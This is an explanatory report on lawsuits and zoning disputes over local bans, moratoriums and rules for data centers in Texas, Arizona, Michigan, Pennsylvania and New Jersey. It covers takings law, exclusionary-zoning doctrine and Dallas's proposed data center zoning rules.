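RCM Hill built its claim on the difference between what it had agreed to pay for the land and what the land was worth for farming. With 800 acres, the arithmetic is:

- **Contract price:** 800 × $100,000 = $80 million.
- **Value as farmland:** 800 × $7,100 = $5.68 million.
- **Difference:** $74.32 million, or 92.9% of the contract price.

The calculation is approximate because the company said it had "more than" 800 acres under contract, and the $7,100 figure is the county appraisal district's 2025 value for most of the land.

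The figures do not support a *Lucas* claim, because the owners could still farm land worth more than $5 million. RCM Hill argued that a data center was the only economically viable use at the price it had agreed to pay. That reasoning is circular, because a buyer could turn almost any restriction into a total loss by agreeing to a price that only the prohibited use could justify.

A permanent 92.9% drop in value would still be a severe economic impact under *Penn Central*, but it might not be enough to require compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickyards in a residential area, although the owner said it cut the value of his land by 92.5%, from $800,000 to $60,000.

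RCM Hill also did not own the land. If the pause had ended the deals, the four landowners would have lost the chance to sell for $80 million but kept their farmland. The company would have lost its deposits and the money it had spent on studies, nearly $1 million in all, unless the contracts obliged it to buy anyway. It said its contracts were worth "less than zero", which would be true only if it could not get out of them.

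The company's contractual right to buy the land for $80 million could still have been worth far more than the company had spent. For that right to be worth $100 million, the land would have to be worth $180 million, or about $225,000 an acre. That is possible for a site with 1,235 MW of power, but the grid operator had not yet allocated any power to it, and the company had not yet raised the $61.75 million deposit.

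Contract rights can be property, and RCM Hill cited a federal appeals court decision that treated an option to buy land as property in a due process case. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that had a contract to buy steel below the market price. The government had requisitioned the manufacturer's entire output during the First World War, and the Court held that this frustrated Omnia's contract but did not take it. Hill County could have made the same argument about the land contracts.

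K&L Gates advises companies to state in their contracts who owns any claim for compensation from the government. Otherwise, a buyer and a seller might both claim the same loss.

The other *Penn Central* factors are less one-sided. RCM Hill had little money at stake for a project of this size, but it could reasonably expect the county to leave the site alone, since Texas counties mostly cannot zone. The three commissioners who passed the moratorium had also heard their own lawyer doubt its legality. That makes the county's conduct look bad, but courts normally strike down an impermissible government act instead of ordering compensation for it. The Supreme Court wrote of such acts in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) that "no amount of compensation can authorize such action." RCM Hill argued that the county owed compensation as well, from the moment it adopted the moratorium.

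### How courts measure a temporary taking

If a court had found a taking, it would not have awarded the full $74.32 million for a one-year pause, because the owner would still have had the land when the pause ended. Courts have used several measures for temporary takings, including the fair rent for the period and the return an owner would have earned on the lost value. They generally do not award profits from a business the owner hoped to run on the land.

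A case from Pleasant Grove, Alabama, shows how small the result can be. The city approved an apartment complex and then banned new apartments after residents objected. In *Wheeler v. City of Pleasant Grove* (1990), a federal appeals court compared the value of the property with the apartments ($2.3 million) and without them ($200,000). It counted only a quarter of the $2.1 million difference, because lenders would have financed the rest. It then applied a 9.77% annual return for the 14 months the ban had delayed the project:

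$525,000 × 9.77% × 14/12 ≈ $59,800

The owners had shown a 91% loss in value, and they received less than 3% of it.

The table applies the same method to Hill County, assuming an annual return of 8%. The moratorium lasted 23 days, but the table also shows the result for a full year. The first two rows treat RCM Hill as if it had owned the land, an assumption that favors the company.

| Loss on which the return is calculated | Amount | One year | 23 days |
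|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference between contract price and farm value | $74.3 million | $5.9 million | $375,000 |
| A quarter of that difference, as in Pleasant Grove | $18.6 million | $1.5 million | $94,000 |
| The company's own spending | $1 million | $80,000 | $5,000 |

None of these figures is close to $100 million, and all of them assume that the company could first prove a taking.

RCM Hill's complaint put the county's possible exposure at $100 million, but the company did not show how it had calculated that figure either. Elsewhere it warned of losses "running into the hundreds of millions of dollars", and in its formal request for compensation it left the amount to the judge or jury. A plaintiff can include a large figure in a complaint before it has evidence for it.

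### A lost place in the power queue

The developers' best argument is that a temporary pause can cause a lasting loss. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* depends on land recovering its value when the pause ends. If a project loses its place in the power queue during the pause, the land's value might not recover, because a site without power is worth little to a data center company. RCM Hill said that missing Batch Zero would "destroy or substantially impair" its project.

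This is a good argument in principle, but it might not produce a nine-figure award. RCM Hill itself estimated that missing Batch Zero would delay the project by one to two years. At the same 8% rate, receiving $74.3 million two years late costs about $10.6 million. To recover much more, the company would have to prove that the project would have succeeded on time and that the delay made it fail. It would need evidence about how much power it would have received, whether it could have raised the deposit, and whether a tenant would have signed.

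A court might also decide that a place in the queue is not property, because ERCOT, the grid operator, could change the conditions for keeping it and has done so. The county could argue that ERCOT's rules caused the loss, but that argument is weaker if officials knew about the deadline when they voted.

RCM Hill's problem was simpler, because the county repealed the moratorium before the first deadline. A developer who owns its land, has a signed tenant and misses a power deadline during a moratorium would have a much better case. No such case appears to have reached judgment by early December.

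### Why small counties still take the threat seriously

A weak takings claim can still be expensive for a local government. Hill County has about 36,000 residents, so a $100 million judgment would come to about $2,800 per person. Even if the commissioners put the chance of such a judgment at only 2%, the expected cost would be $2 million.

The county would also have to pay its own lawyers, and possibly RCM Hill's. A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1988, lets a court order the losing side in a Section 1983 case to pay the winner's reasonable attorney's fees. A developer who wins can usually recover fees, but a county that wins can recover them only if the suit was frivolous or groundless.

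A county can limit this risk by repealing its moratorium early. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), drivers won a preliminary injunction against a Virginia law, but the state repealed the law before a final judgment. The Supreme Court held that the drivers could not recover their attorney's fees because they had not won a lasting judgment. If RCM Hill had asked only for an order blocking the moratorium, the repeal would probably have ended both its case and its chance of recovering fees.

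The takings claim could continue after the repeal because *First English* allows compensation for the period before a repeal. RCM Hill could have kept seeking payment for those 23 days, and even an award of a few thousand dollars would have let it ask for attorney's fees. A judge can reduce or refuse fees when a plaintiff wins very little, but the county would have had to keep paying its own lawyers to get that ruling. Paying $100,000 to end the case therefore looks reasonable, even if the county owed no compensation.

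Insurance may not help much, because liability policies for public bodies often exclude takings claims, and those that pay for a defense may not pay a judgment. A judgment in the millions would be harder to pay than the $100,000 settlement, which County Judge Shane Brassell said would not cost residents any services, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*.

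On its due process claim, RCM Hill sought damages from the county and from the three commissioners who had voted for the moratorium, whom it sued in their individual capacities. The company conceded that legislative immunity might protect them for their votes. Courts generally give local legislators that protection, but being sued personally may still worry a commissioner.

The threat of damages probably works best against local governments with both a small budget and doubtful authority to act. A government with free lawyers, like Hawkins County, could still have to pay the other side's fees.

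### Arizona's compensation law

A developer in Arizona may be able to get compensation without meeting the Supreme Court's tests. Under Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, an owner can claim compensation when a new land use law reduces existing rights to use a property and lowers its market value. The loss does not have to be total or even severe. In November, the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* (2026) still described the law as an obstacle to local restrictions.

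Phoenix had no rules specific to data centers until it restricted them in July 2025. Eleven landowners then filed claims totaling nearly $753 million, according to AZBEX, a construction trade publication. The claims ranged from $10 million to $155.4 million. The owners say data centers had been a permitted use on their land and that building one would now require a costly, difficult rezoning.

One of them, West Buckeye Rd LP, has sued in state court. It says its 70 acres lost more than $54 million in value, or about $770,000 an acre, and that meeting the new standards would cost at least $9 million more. The claimed loss per acre is many times larger than RCM Hill's, which is less surprising given that the Phoenix property is in an established data center market and the company is claiming a permanent loss on land it owns. The figures are the owner's estimates, and an appraiser for the city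 could reach a much lower number.

Proposition 207 lets a city avoid paying compensation by waiving the new rule for an owner who makes a claim. AZBEX reported that Phoenix had already done this for two owners, whose claims totaled $122.8 million, and was working on a waiver for a third, Aligned Data Centers. Aligned wants to turn a vacant office park into a data center campus, according to ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims*.

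The waivers save the city money, but its new zoning then does not apply to some of the sites where developers most want to build. If Phoenix granted waivers to all eleven owners, it would pay nothing and the restrictions would mainly affect people who had not filed claims.

Cities can also defend a restriction as a health or safety rule, which Proposition 207 exempts. A limit on generator exhaust would fit that exemption better than a general ban on data centers. The law protects only the holder of title to the land, and only against rules adopted after that owner acquired it. A company with contracts to buy land, as RCM Hill had in Texas, would have to rely on the landowners to make the claim.

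## Whether a town may exclude data centers altogether

Some states, such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, limit a municipality's power to exclude a lawful business from its whole territory, so a court there may strike down a town's ban even if the town owes the developer no compensation. New Jersey seems to give towns more freedom to exclude businesses, and more than 25 municipalities there had banned data centers by early August 2026.

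A council defending a moratorium has to explain why it needs time, while one defending a permanent ban has to explain why no site in town is suitable, including the industrial park. Judges usually defer to zoning partly because it gives each use a place, so a factory barred from a residential street can open elsewhere in town. Under a total ban, the factory has to go to another town, whose residents had no say in the decision. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court gave roughly this reason when it struck down a township's quarry ban in *Exton Quarries v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (1967).

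### Michigan's statute and the Saline Township suit

Under section 207 of Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act, a township may not totally prohibit a land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the township or the surrounding area. The prohibition can still stand if the use is unlawful or the township has no appropriate place for it. A developer's case therefore depends mainly on three points:

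- **Total prohibition:** The township's zoning has to shut data centers out everywhere. Refusing one site is generally lawful if another district allows them.
- **Need:** The developer has to show that the township or the area around it needs a data center. The statute does not define "need".
- **Location:** Some land in the township has to suit a data center.

Related Digital made this argument in 2025, before most of the other developers' suits. It wanted to build a data center on 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, which has 2,277 people and is near Ann Arbor. The township board voted 4-1 against rezoning the land, and the company and the landowners sued two days later, on September 12, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. They alleged, in passages of the complaint published by The Sun Times News, that the township's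 zoning excluded data centers from the whole township as well as from their land.

Need would have been harder to prove. A data center near Ann Arbor can serve users in Texas, so national demand for computing doesn't show that the area needs one. Related Digital could have cited Oracle and OpenAI's support for the $7 billion project (ClickOnDetroit, 2026). But every developer who sues wants to build, so the requirement would mean little if that alone proved need.

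No judge decided the question because the township settled within weeks. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, had warned residents that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages, and that a northern Michigan township had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. He called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible." He was probably referring to Peninsula Township, which lost to a group of wineries over limits on their business, so that judgment offers little guidance on exclusionary zoning. Still, $50 million would come to about $22,000 per resident of Saline Township.

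The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. It lets the project go ahead and includes $8 million for area fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community investment, according to Planet Detroit. These payments total about 0.2% of the project's cost. The township also got limits that an ordinary industrial rezoning would not have imposed. Under the terms described in The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*, the owners can use the land only for a data center and farming, and cannot enlarge the site.

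Residents then tried to undo the deal. In January 2026 the board rezoned the land "as ordered by" the court, but reversed the vote later that month. The township's lawyer, David Landry, explained that a court cannot order a municipality to zone in a particular way. The Michigan Supreme Court held the same in *Schwartz v. City of Flint* (1986), though a judge can protect a specific, reasonable use of the land. The reversal did not affect the project, but it left residents with no rezoning to challenge in a referendum.

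In February a judge refused to let a resident intervene in the case. By then the developers had paid a nonrefundable $40 million deposit to the utility DTE Energy, Planet Detroit reported. They broke ground in June, according to Michigan Public (2026). Residents of Trenton, Ohio, acted sooner, asking to join Prologis's suit a week after the company filed it.

### Pennsylvania's rule on excluded uses

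Pennsylvania's rule, which comes mostly from court decisions, is tougher on municipalities. Once a developer shows that an ordinance excludes a legitimate business from the whole municipality, the municipality has to justify the exclusion. The developer does not have to prove that anyone needs the business. In *Beaver Gasoline Co. v. Osborne Borough* (1971), the state's Supreme Court ruled against a borough that had banned gas stations and could not justify the ban.

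If the developer wins, the court can order approval of the proposed project instead of making the developer wait for a new ordinance. A township that bans data centers could therefore end up with one in a place it would not have chosen.

Pennsylvania municipalities can reduce this risk in two ways. They can declare their own zoning defective and take up to 180 days to fix it. During that period they don't have to consider new proposals from landowners to correct the same defect, which gives them a little of the time a moratorium would give a town elsewhere. They can also plan jointly with their neighbors. A court then considers whether the use is available within a reasonable area covered by the joint plan, so one township can allow data centers and another can allow quarries.

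Developers have also challenged ordinances that nominally allow data centers. By spring 2026, one had sued over a Pennsylvania township's height and noise limits, claiming they made a data center impractical, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and Land Use*. Exclusion is harder to prove in such a case than under a total ban. A developer can often put up a lower building or buy quieter fans, and higher costs alone don't show that a township has excluded data centers.

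### What New Jersey law requires

New Jersey's most useful precedent on excluding businesses is *Duffcon Concrete Products v. Cresskill* (1949), in which the state Supreme Court let a small residential borough keep out all heavy industry. The court reasoned that a borough could consider the whole region, which had suitable industrial land outside the borough. The state's best-known limits on exclusionary zoning, from the *Mount Laurel* decisions, concern affordable housing.

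The towns with bans can make the same argument about data centers. New Jersey has 564 municipalities, so 25 bans cover less than 5% of them, and a 300 MW campus is already under construction in Vineland. The argument weakens as more towns adopt bans. It also suits a town with no suitable site better than one that had set aside a site for data centers, as Monroe Township had. Jim Maley, a commissioner in the borough of Collingswood, said during the borough's debate that "there's no place in this town you can put a data center," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026). Maley abstained from the vote on Collingswood's ban and is the lawyer for the developer suing Monroe.

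Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, told Hayes that the bans are on firm legal ground because the state's Municipal Land Use Law "has municipal right at the front of it." He may be right about the bans, but the name is poor evidence, since much of that law tells municipalities what they can't do. Under *Riggs v. Long Beach Township* (1988), a zoning ordinance must:

- advance one of the purposes of the Municipal Land Use Law;
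- be substantially consistent with the land use and housing parts of the town's master plan, or qualify for an exception;
- respect constitutional limits;
- follow the required procedures.

A master plan is a planning board's long-term guide to how a town should develop. The board has up to 35 days to check a proposed ordinance against the plan. Elected officials can still adopt an ordinance that is inconsistent with the plan if a majority of the full governing body votes for it and records the reasons.

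Cherry Hill's ban is a good model for excluding data centers. A planner told the township that data centers' size, appearance, and use of land, water and energy conflicted with the goals of its master plan, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. No developer had approached the township. A developer could still ask its zoning board for a use variance, which allows a prohibited use on a particular site, but such variances are hard to get.

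*Manalapan Realty v. Township Committee of Manalapan* (1995) is a bad precedent for developers. Manalapan had changed its zoning to keep out a Home Depot after the landowner applied to build one. The state Supreme Court upheld the change and held that an ordinance can be "substantially consistent" with a master plan despite some conflict, as long as it does not undermine the plan's basic goals. Developers now have more protection. A state law that took effect in 2011 generally requires a town to judge an application by the rules in force when the developer submitted it, unless the new rules concern health or safety.

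### New Jersey's stricter rule for moratoriums

New Jersey courts are much stricter about moratoriums. *Moratoriums; interim zoning* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023) forbids stopping development "in order to prepare a master plan and development regulations", which is the usual purpose of a moratorium elsewhere. The health exception is also hard to use. In 1989 Peskoe, a state judge, struck down Middletown's moratorium because the health officer's opinion lacked a factual basis. The opinion in *NJ Shore Builders v. Mayor* contrasts the "strict necessity test" for moratoriums with the deference judges usually give zoning.

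These limits probably led some cautious towns to go straight to bans. Pemberton adopted the state's first ban on February 20, 2026, according to Pinelands Alliance's *Data Center Victories* (2026).

An ordinance introduced in Manalapan in June 2026 would remove data centers from the permitted uses in five zones while the township reviews whether they belong in any of them (Manalapan Township, 2026). It sounds milder than a ban, but it may be riskier in court because a developer could call it an interim zoning ordinance, which state law forbids without a health emergency.

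### Andover Township

Andover had prepared for a data center on more than 90 acres off Stickles Pond Road. Mayor Tom Walsh said the data center could bring in $5 million a year for 30 years, according to Township Journal. After an angry meeting on May 7, 2026, the township committee introduced a ban on May 12. The Land Use Board found the ban consistent with the master plan on May 19, and the committee adopted it unanimously on May 28.

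National Land Developers sued in state court on July 10. Its reported claims concern how Andover adopted the ban more than the township's power to exclude data centers. The company says the board's review was "perfunctory and meritless" and contradicted the board's actions on three earlier ordinances. It also objects to how quickly the township adopted the ban. The township's attorney had noted that adoption came only 16 days after introduction, although a consistency review usually takes 30 to 45 days.

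The complaint about speed looks weak because the board had up to 35 days for its review and finished in seven. The consistency claim is stronger, since Andover had worked to add to its master plan a redevelopment plan that allowed a data center, and a judge might doubt that a ban is consistent with that master plan. But a master plan can be consistent with either choice, and even an inconsistent ban might survive. Township Journal's *Andover, Hardyston move toward banning data centers* explains that the committee could have overridden the board by resolution after the review period. If Andover lost on this ground, it could probably record its reasons and vote again.

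The suit may end before a judge considers any of this. Andover asked the court to dismiss it because National Land Developers does not own the site and, according to the township, no longer had an agreement to buy it when the company sued. The owner, BHT Properties, wrote that it intends to build a previously approved warehouse project instead. The township also says the developer never formally served it with the complaint, according to InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover*.

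State law lets people sue over land they have a right to acquire, so a buyer whose contract is still in force could probably proceed with the suit. A company without one would have nowhere to build even if it won. The court scheduled a hearing for October 7, but no outcome appears to have been reported by early December. Hayes wrote that the case could affect dozens of other municipalities. If the court dismisses the case because the developer has no stake in the land, it will not settle whether those municipalities' bans are valid.

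### Monroe Township

Hexa Builders, the developer in Monroe, owns its site, about 170 acres of farmland that it acquired for $5 million in 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The township adopted a redevelopment plan allowing warehouses there and added data centers to the permitted uses in March 2025. On January 8, 2026, the township's planning board approved two warehouses totaling about 1.6 million square feet.

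The council reversed course over the next few months, according to McKillop (2026), in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*:

- **Late January:** The council asks the planning board to write standards for data centers, including limits on noise, emissions and water use.
- **March 11:** The council pulls a draft ordinance containing the standards from its agenda.
- **March 25:** It introduces an ordinance removing data centers from Hexa's redevelopment plan.
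- **April 8:** It introduces a townwide ban. On the same day, Hexa applies to turn one of the approved warehouses into a data center.
- **April 22:** The council adopts both ordinances.
- **May 12:** The planning board finds Hexa's application incomplete, one day before the ordinances take effect.

Monroe Township's *Draft Ordinance* (2026) also included a moratorium that would have lasted until state or federal officials regulated the source of data centers' electricity. The moratorium would probably have been illegal because it included neither an end date nor a finding of a health danger, but the permanent ban that replaced it may be valid.

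Hexa sued Monroe in state court on June 5 on 20 counts, seeking more than $300 million on each, or 60 times what it paid for the land. It says Monroe broke state land-use law, failed to give required notice, treated data centers worse than similar uses, impaired contracts and violated the First Amendment. It also relies on New Jersey's "square corners" doctrine, which requires government to deal fairly with the public and not exploit technicalities. Monroe moved the case to federal court in July.

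The township responds that it may change its zoning when residents object, that data centers have different power and cooling needs from warehouses, and that Hexa has no contract promising it a data center. It also says Hexa's application was incomplete because it lacked a new certificate from the state commission that oversees the Pinelands, a protected region of southern New Jersey. Hexa says the filing for its warehouses was enough.

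The certificate may matter more than the constitutional claims. In *Dunbar Homes v. Franklin Township* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an application locks in the existing rules only if it includes everything the town requires. Hexa applied two weeks before the council adopted the ban, so a complete application might have entitled it to a decision under the old zoning. McKillop writes that the certificate could affect seven of the counts.

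Two clauses in Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026) look vulnerable. One cancels any right to a data center under an earlier approval unless the data center is already operating. A town cannot override protections that state law gives to approved projects, although Hexa's January approval covered only warehouses. The other makes it a violation even to apply to build a data center. That seems to conflict with an owner's right under state law to seek a use variance, a right that Cherry Hill left intact. A judge could strike both clauses and leave the rest of the ban in force.

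The council gave thin but relevant reasons for the ban: the buildings' scale, possible noise, backup power and "limited community integration". It provided no measurements, but ordinary zoning does not require the kind of findings that Imperial County needed for its emergency moratorium. Mayor Gregory Wolfe gave Hexa a better argument on March 25, when he said officials would "deny any applications for that use" until they had an ordinance in place (Janoski, 2026, *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*). The planning board has to apply the existing law until the council changes it.

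### The free-speech claim

Hexa argues that data centers carry email, social media and other communication, so a ban on them burdens everyone's speech. The best precedent for this claim is *Schad v. Borough of Mount Ephraim* (1981), also a New Jersey case, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a boroughwide ban on live entertainment because the borough had not justified excluding a form of protected expression.

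Unlike a building full of servers, however, a live performance is itself expression. Ronald Chen, a constitutional scholar at Rutgers Law School, told Janoski that under Hexa's theory almost any utility would have First Amendment protection, which "would make local government impossible." Hexa also says in its equal protection claim that data centers are similar to warehouses. A company can plead both claims, but the comparison to warehouses weakens the case for treating data centers like newspapers.

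The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) made similar objections in a friend-of-the-court brief dated November 10. EPIC, a privacy organization that joined the brief, says the Pinelands Alliance joined it too. Monroe's definition of a data center closely follows the one in the Pinelands Alliance's *Model Ordinance Data Centers 2026* (2026), but this probably does not hurt Monroe much because towns often copy definitions.

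The brief is the latest reported step in the case. Monroe had asked on July 28 for permission to file a motion to dismiss, and in early August Hexa asked the judge to send most of the state-law claims back to state court. Monroe has said it will also ask for those claims to be sent back if the federal claims are dismissed. A state judge is therefore likely to decide whether the ban is valid under New Jersey's land-use law, even if Monroe wins in federal court.

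### Allowing data centers in one small district

A town can avoid most claims of total exclusion by allowing data centers in one industrial district, and it can require a special use permit if it wants to review each project. The district does not have to include the land the developer bought. In Michigan, such a district would generally defeat a claim that the township prohibits data centers everywhere, and in Pennsylvania it would usually leave the burden of proof on the developer.

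It has to be possible to build a data center in the district, though. If existing factories fill the district, or its setbacks leave no room for a building, a court may find that the town has excluded data centers in practice. The table shows how much land a setback on all four sides would leave on two square parcels, the larger of which is the size of the Saline Township site.

| Setback | Land left on 100 acres | Land left on 575 acres |
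|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 65 acres | 487 acres |
| 500 feet | 27 acres | 368 acres |
| 1,000 feet | 0.2 acres | 207 acres |

With a 1,000-foot setback, the smaller parcel has room for a house but not a data center. If every parcel in the district were that size, the town could hardly claim to allow data centers. On the larger parcel, the same rule would be a reasonable way to protect neighbors from noise. A judge would therefore need to know what land is available and whether a developer could combine parcels.

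Pennsylvania courts have rejected token districts for housing. In 1975 the state Supreme Court ruled against Willistown Township, which allowed apartments on only 80 of its 11,589 acres, or 0.7%. Courts generally don't require a fair share of land for businesses, so a data center district of that size might be acceptable if someone could build there. Eighty acres is more than ten times the size of the Bethlehem project's site.

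It is harder to say whether a size cap amounts to a ban. A township that allows 20 MW data centers but not 250 MW ones could argue that it has only limited the size of a permitted use. A developer could answer that a hyperscale campus is a different kind of business, which the township has excluded completely. The township probably has the better argument, since zoning often limits the size of buildings. As of early December, no court appears to have decided this question for data centers.

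## Dallas and other Texas cities: zoning rules in place of a ban

Dallas has neither banned nor paused data centers. In August 2026, five of its council members asked for a separate zoning category, which would let the city write rules for data centers and perhaps vote on individual projects. As of early December, the council had not adopted one. Texas cities have the zoning power that most Texas counties lack, but state law limits how long they can pause projects, which makes a zoning amendment more attractive than a moratorium. State law also protects developers who apply before the rules change, so an amendment could come too late to cover the largest project now proposed in Dallas.

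### What Dallas cannot refuse

In August, Dallas classified data centers as communications exchange facilities, a type of local utility that its code allows in non-residential and mixed-use districts, according to *Dallas could be next Texas city to regulate data center land use* (Cardona, 2026). The term "communications exchange facility" suggests a building for telephone switches, which would use far less power than an AI campus.

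In many of those districts a communications exchange facility is a use by right, so the council never votes on a data center that meets the written standards. Council members can't reject it over grid strain, neighbors' objections or a preference for apartments on the site. The city can still enforce its building codes and general noise limits. It can also refuse a tax abatement, or a rezoning if the code doesn't allow data centers on the developer's chosen site.

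Large projects are already going ahead in Dallas. Equinix is developing an $836 million facility on Mockingbird Lane, according to *City Hall Roundup*, a column on the local real estate site CandysDirt.

### The request from five council members

Chad West, who represents District 1 on the Dallas City Council, filed a memo by August 12 that four colleagues (Zarin Gracey, Laura Cadena, Gay Donnell Willis and Paul Ridley) also signed. They asked the city to start a public hearing on its development code, which could consider new rules for communications exchange facilities, a new land use just for data centers, or both. Ruby (2026), in *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control*, reported that the five wanted a vote on the separate land use. The council has 15 members, so they would need at least three more votes to pass it.

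West wrote that data centers were spreading through Dallas with "very little tailored oversight". He said residents worried about energy, water and whether such buildings belong in a city, and that data centers in Dallas should be regulated "appropriately rather than allowed by right." He didn't mention the lawsuits against other localities in his published reasons, so it is a guess that fear of a lawsuit led him to ask for zoning rules instead of a ban.

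No council member appears to have publicly opposed the request. Supporters of data centers in Texas generally cite investment and property tax revenue. Dallas has had less public conflict over data centers than several of its neighbors. In 2025 the developer Ray Washburne, frustrated with the city's convention center plans, threatened to sell the former Dallas Morning News headquarters to a data center company. The city later bought much of the property for $51 million. *City Hall Roundup* doesn't say that the threat caused the purchase, but the threat was probably more credible because the council could do little to stop a data center there.

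### The Market Hall campus

Crow Holdings, a Dallas real estate firm, plans a 245 MW campus on about 40 acres along the Stemmons corridor, northwest of downtown. CleanArc Data Centers (2026), which is leading the development, announced in February that the first building would be ready in late 2027. That building would use 70 MW and stand on vacant land. In July, *Dallas Market Hall could be demolished for data center project* (Stegall, 2026) reported that the rest of the campus could replace the hall, a longtime event center. The hall has stopped taking bookings while Crow considers what to do with it.

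The campus would need about as much power as Prologis's project in Trenton, Ohio, but on an unusually small site. It would need about 6 MW per acre, compared with 2.5 for the 300 MW proposal near Syracuse, New York. A developer with hundreds of acres of farmland can put the fans and generators far from the nearest house, which is much harder on 40 acres in the middle of a city.

### The staff proposal

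The council's Economic Development Committee was due to hear the staff's preliminary recommendations at 3 p.m. on December 7, with no vote scheduled. The details come from The Dallas Focal's *Dallas Weighs First-Ever Data Center Zoning Rules as Industry Booms* (2026). It is a small outlet, and the staff may change the proposal before the council sees an ordinance. The main recommendations are:

- **A new land use:** The code would define a "Data and Communications Exchange Facility" as one that mainly stores, processes and distributes large amounts of digital data. The definition would not permit cryptocurrency mining.
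- **Size:** Staff divide data centers into four groups, with boundaries at 50,000, 500,000 and 1 million square feet.
- **Type of site:** The rules could differ for reused buildings, vacant lots in built-up areas, former industrial land and undeveloped land.
- **Noise:** Developers of projects subject to the stricter standards would pay for a 72-hour noise study before construction and another study afterward, to show that the site meets the city's limits.
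- **Cooling:** Those projects would need a closed-loop system or one that uses no water.
- **Homes:** Sites next to a residential zoning district would face buffer requirements.

Some data centers would still be allowed by right, depending on their size and type of site, while others would have to meet the extra standards. The Dallas Focal's account doesn't mention a council vote on each project. If the final ordinance contains only standards, West would get tailored oversight, but the council couldn't refuse a project that met them. A special use permit, which Dallas calls a specific use permit, would give the council that power.

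The size groups may also miss the largest users of power. Staff describe buildings of 1 million square feet or more as almost exclusively hyperscale. The Trenton building, designed for 250 MW in 880,000 square feet, would fall into the next smaller group. At the same density, the whole Crow campus would need about 860,000 square feet and its first building about 250,000. A threshold in megawatts, like the 25 MW limits in Trenton and Montgomery County, would better reflect demand on the grid and probably noise.

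The cooling rule could save a lot of water. A 245 MW campus would use about 1.3 million gallons a day at the International Energy Agency's rate for a 100 MW center, and a closed-loop system could avoid most of that. But closed-loop systems often need more fans and electricity, so the rule could make the noise limits harder to meet. In the noise studies, three days of measurements could also easily miss noise from the backup generators.

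A buffer would affect the Crow site more than a rural site. If 40 acres formed a square, a 500-foot buffer along just one side would take up about 15 acres.

Under Texas law, the city's zoning commission must still hold a hearing and make a recommendation on the proposal before the council holds its own hearing and votes. Until then, the current code applies.

### Why a Texas city can pause projects only briefly

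Dallas could have adopted a moratorium while staff worked on the new rules. Texas lets cities do this, but under much tighter limits than most of the moratoriums in other states. Chapter 212 of the Local Government Code requires public notice, hearings and written findings, and it allows a pause on commercial development for either of two reasons:

- **A shortage of public facilities.** The city has to show that new development would exceed the capacity of its water, sewer, storm drainage or streets. The pause lasts 120 days unless the city holds another hearing and justifies an extension. Electricity is not on the list, so a strained grid is not enough.
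- **Inadequate rules.** The city has to show that its existing rules can't prevent the new development from harming public health, safety or welfare. It also has to explain why the alternatives are unsatisfactory and approve a schedule for fixing the problem. The pause lasts 90 days, and extensions can't take the total past 180. The city must then wait two years before pausing the same kind of property again or addressing the same harm with another pause.

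The second reason fits data centers better, but 180 days is not much time to rewrite a zoning code. If Dallas had been able to start a pause on August 12 without hearings, the first 90 days would have ended on November 10, almost four weeks before staff were due to present even preliminary recommendations. A full extension would have lasted until February 8, 2027, which might still have been too early for a final vote.

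A city could try to avoid these limits by classing data centers as heavy industry. The statute covers residential and commercial property, and its definition of commercial property excludes land zoned for heavy industrial use. The city would have to rely on its general home-rule power for a longer pause, and a developer would surely challenge it. The approach wouldn't work well in Dallas, where the code allows data centers in office and mixed-use districts.

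An ordinary zoning amendment has no 180-day limit. A city can spend a year on one, and the new rules stay in force until a later council changes them. But developers can keep applying under the old rules while the council debates.

### Projects that apply before the rules change

Texas's vested rights statute, chapter 245 of the Local Government Code, gives those developers unusually early protection. A city must generally judge a project by the rules in force when the developer filed its first permit application, development plan or plat (a map dividing land into lots). The filing must give the city fair notice of the project. If the project needs a series of permits, the rules from the date of the first application govern all of them. The moratorium law also exempts these projects, so a city can't use a moratorium to take that protection away.

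If Crow files a plan for all 245 MW of its campus before Dallas adopts new rules, it can argue that the old code governs every building, including ones it won't start for years. If it files only for the 70 MW building, the city could argue that the rest is a separate project. There appears to be no public report of what, if anything, Crow has filed.

However, Chapter 245 protects a project from new zoning rules only if they affect certain things, such as landscaping, property classification, lot coverage or building size. Dallas could therefore argue that its noise and cooling rules apply even to projects that have already filed. A new requirement for a council vote would be harder to apply to those projects, because it probably changes how the city classifies the property. Chapter 245 might also protect them from a buffer requirement, since a buffer limits how much of a lot the developer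 can cover.

A developer that wins under chapter 245 gets a court order requiring the city to apply the old rules, but no damages. This reduces what a city's mistakes cost it, but the remedy still suits a developer that mainly wants to build. The protection can last for years, because a city can set an expiration date for a project that makes no progress, but generally no earlier than five years after the first application.

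### Data centers that are already open

New zoning rules can also leave an existing business in violation. Dallas rezoned Ross Avenue and set a deadline for auto repair shops there to close, and in *Mbogo v. City of Dallas* (2018) a state appeals court ruled for the city against the owner of one shop.

In 2023 the Texas Legislature made that kind of deadline much more expensive for cities. If a zoning change would make a current use nonconforming, meaning the new rules no longer allow it, the city must mail the owner and occupants a notice before the hearing. The notice must warn them, in bold type of at least 14 points, that they may lose the right to keep using their property as they do now. They can keep operating unless the city orders them to stop. If it does, the city must either pay the costs of closing or moving plus the property's lost market value, or let the business stay open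 long enough to earn back that amount.

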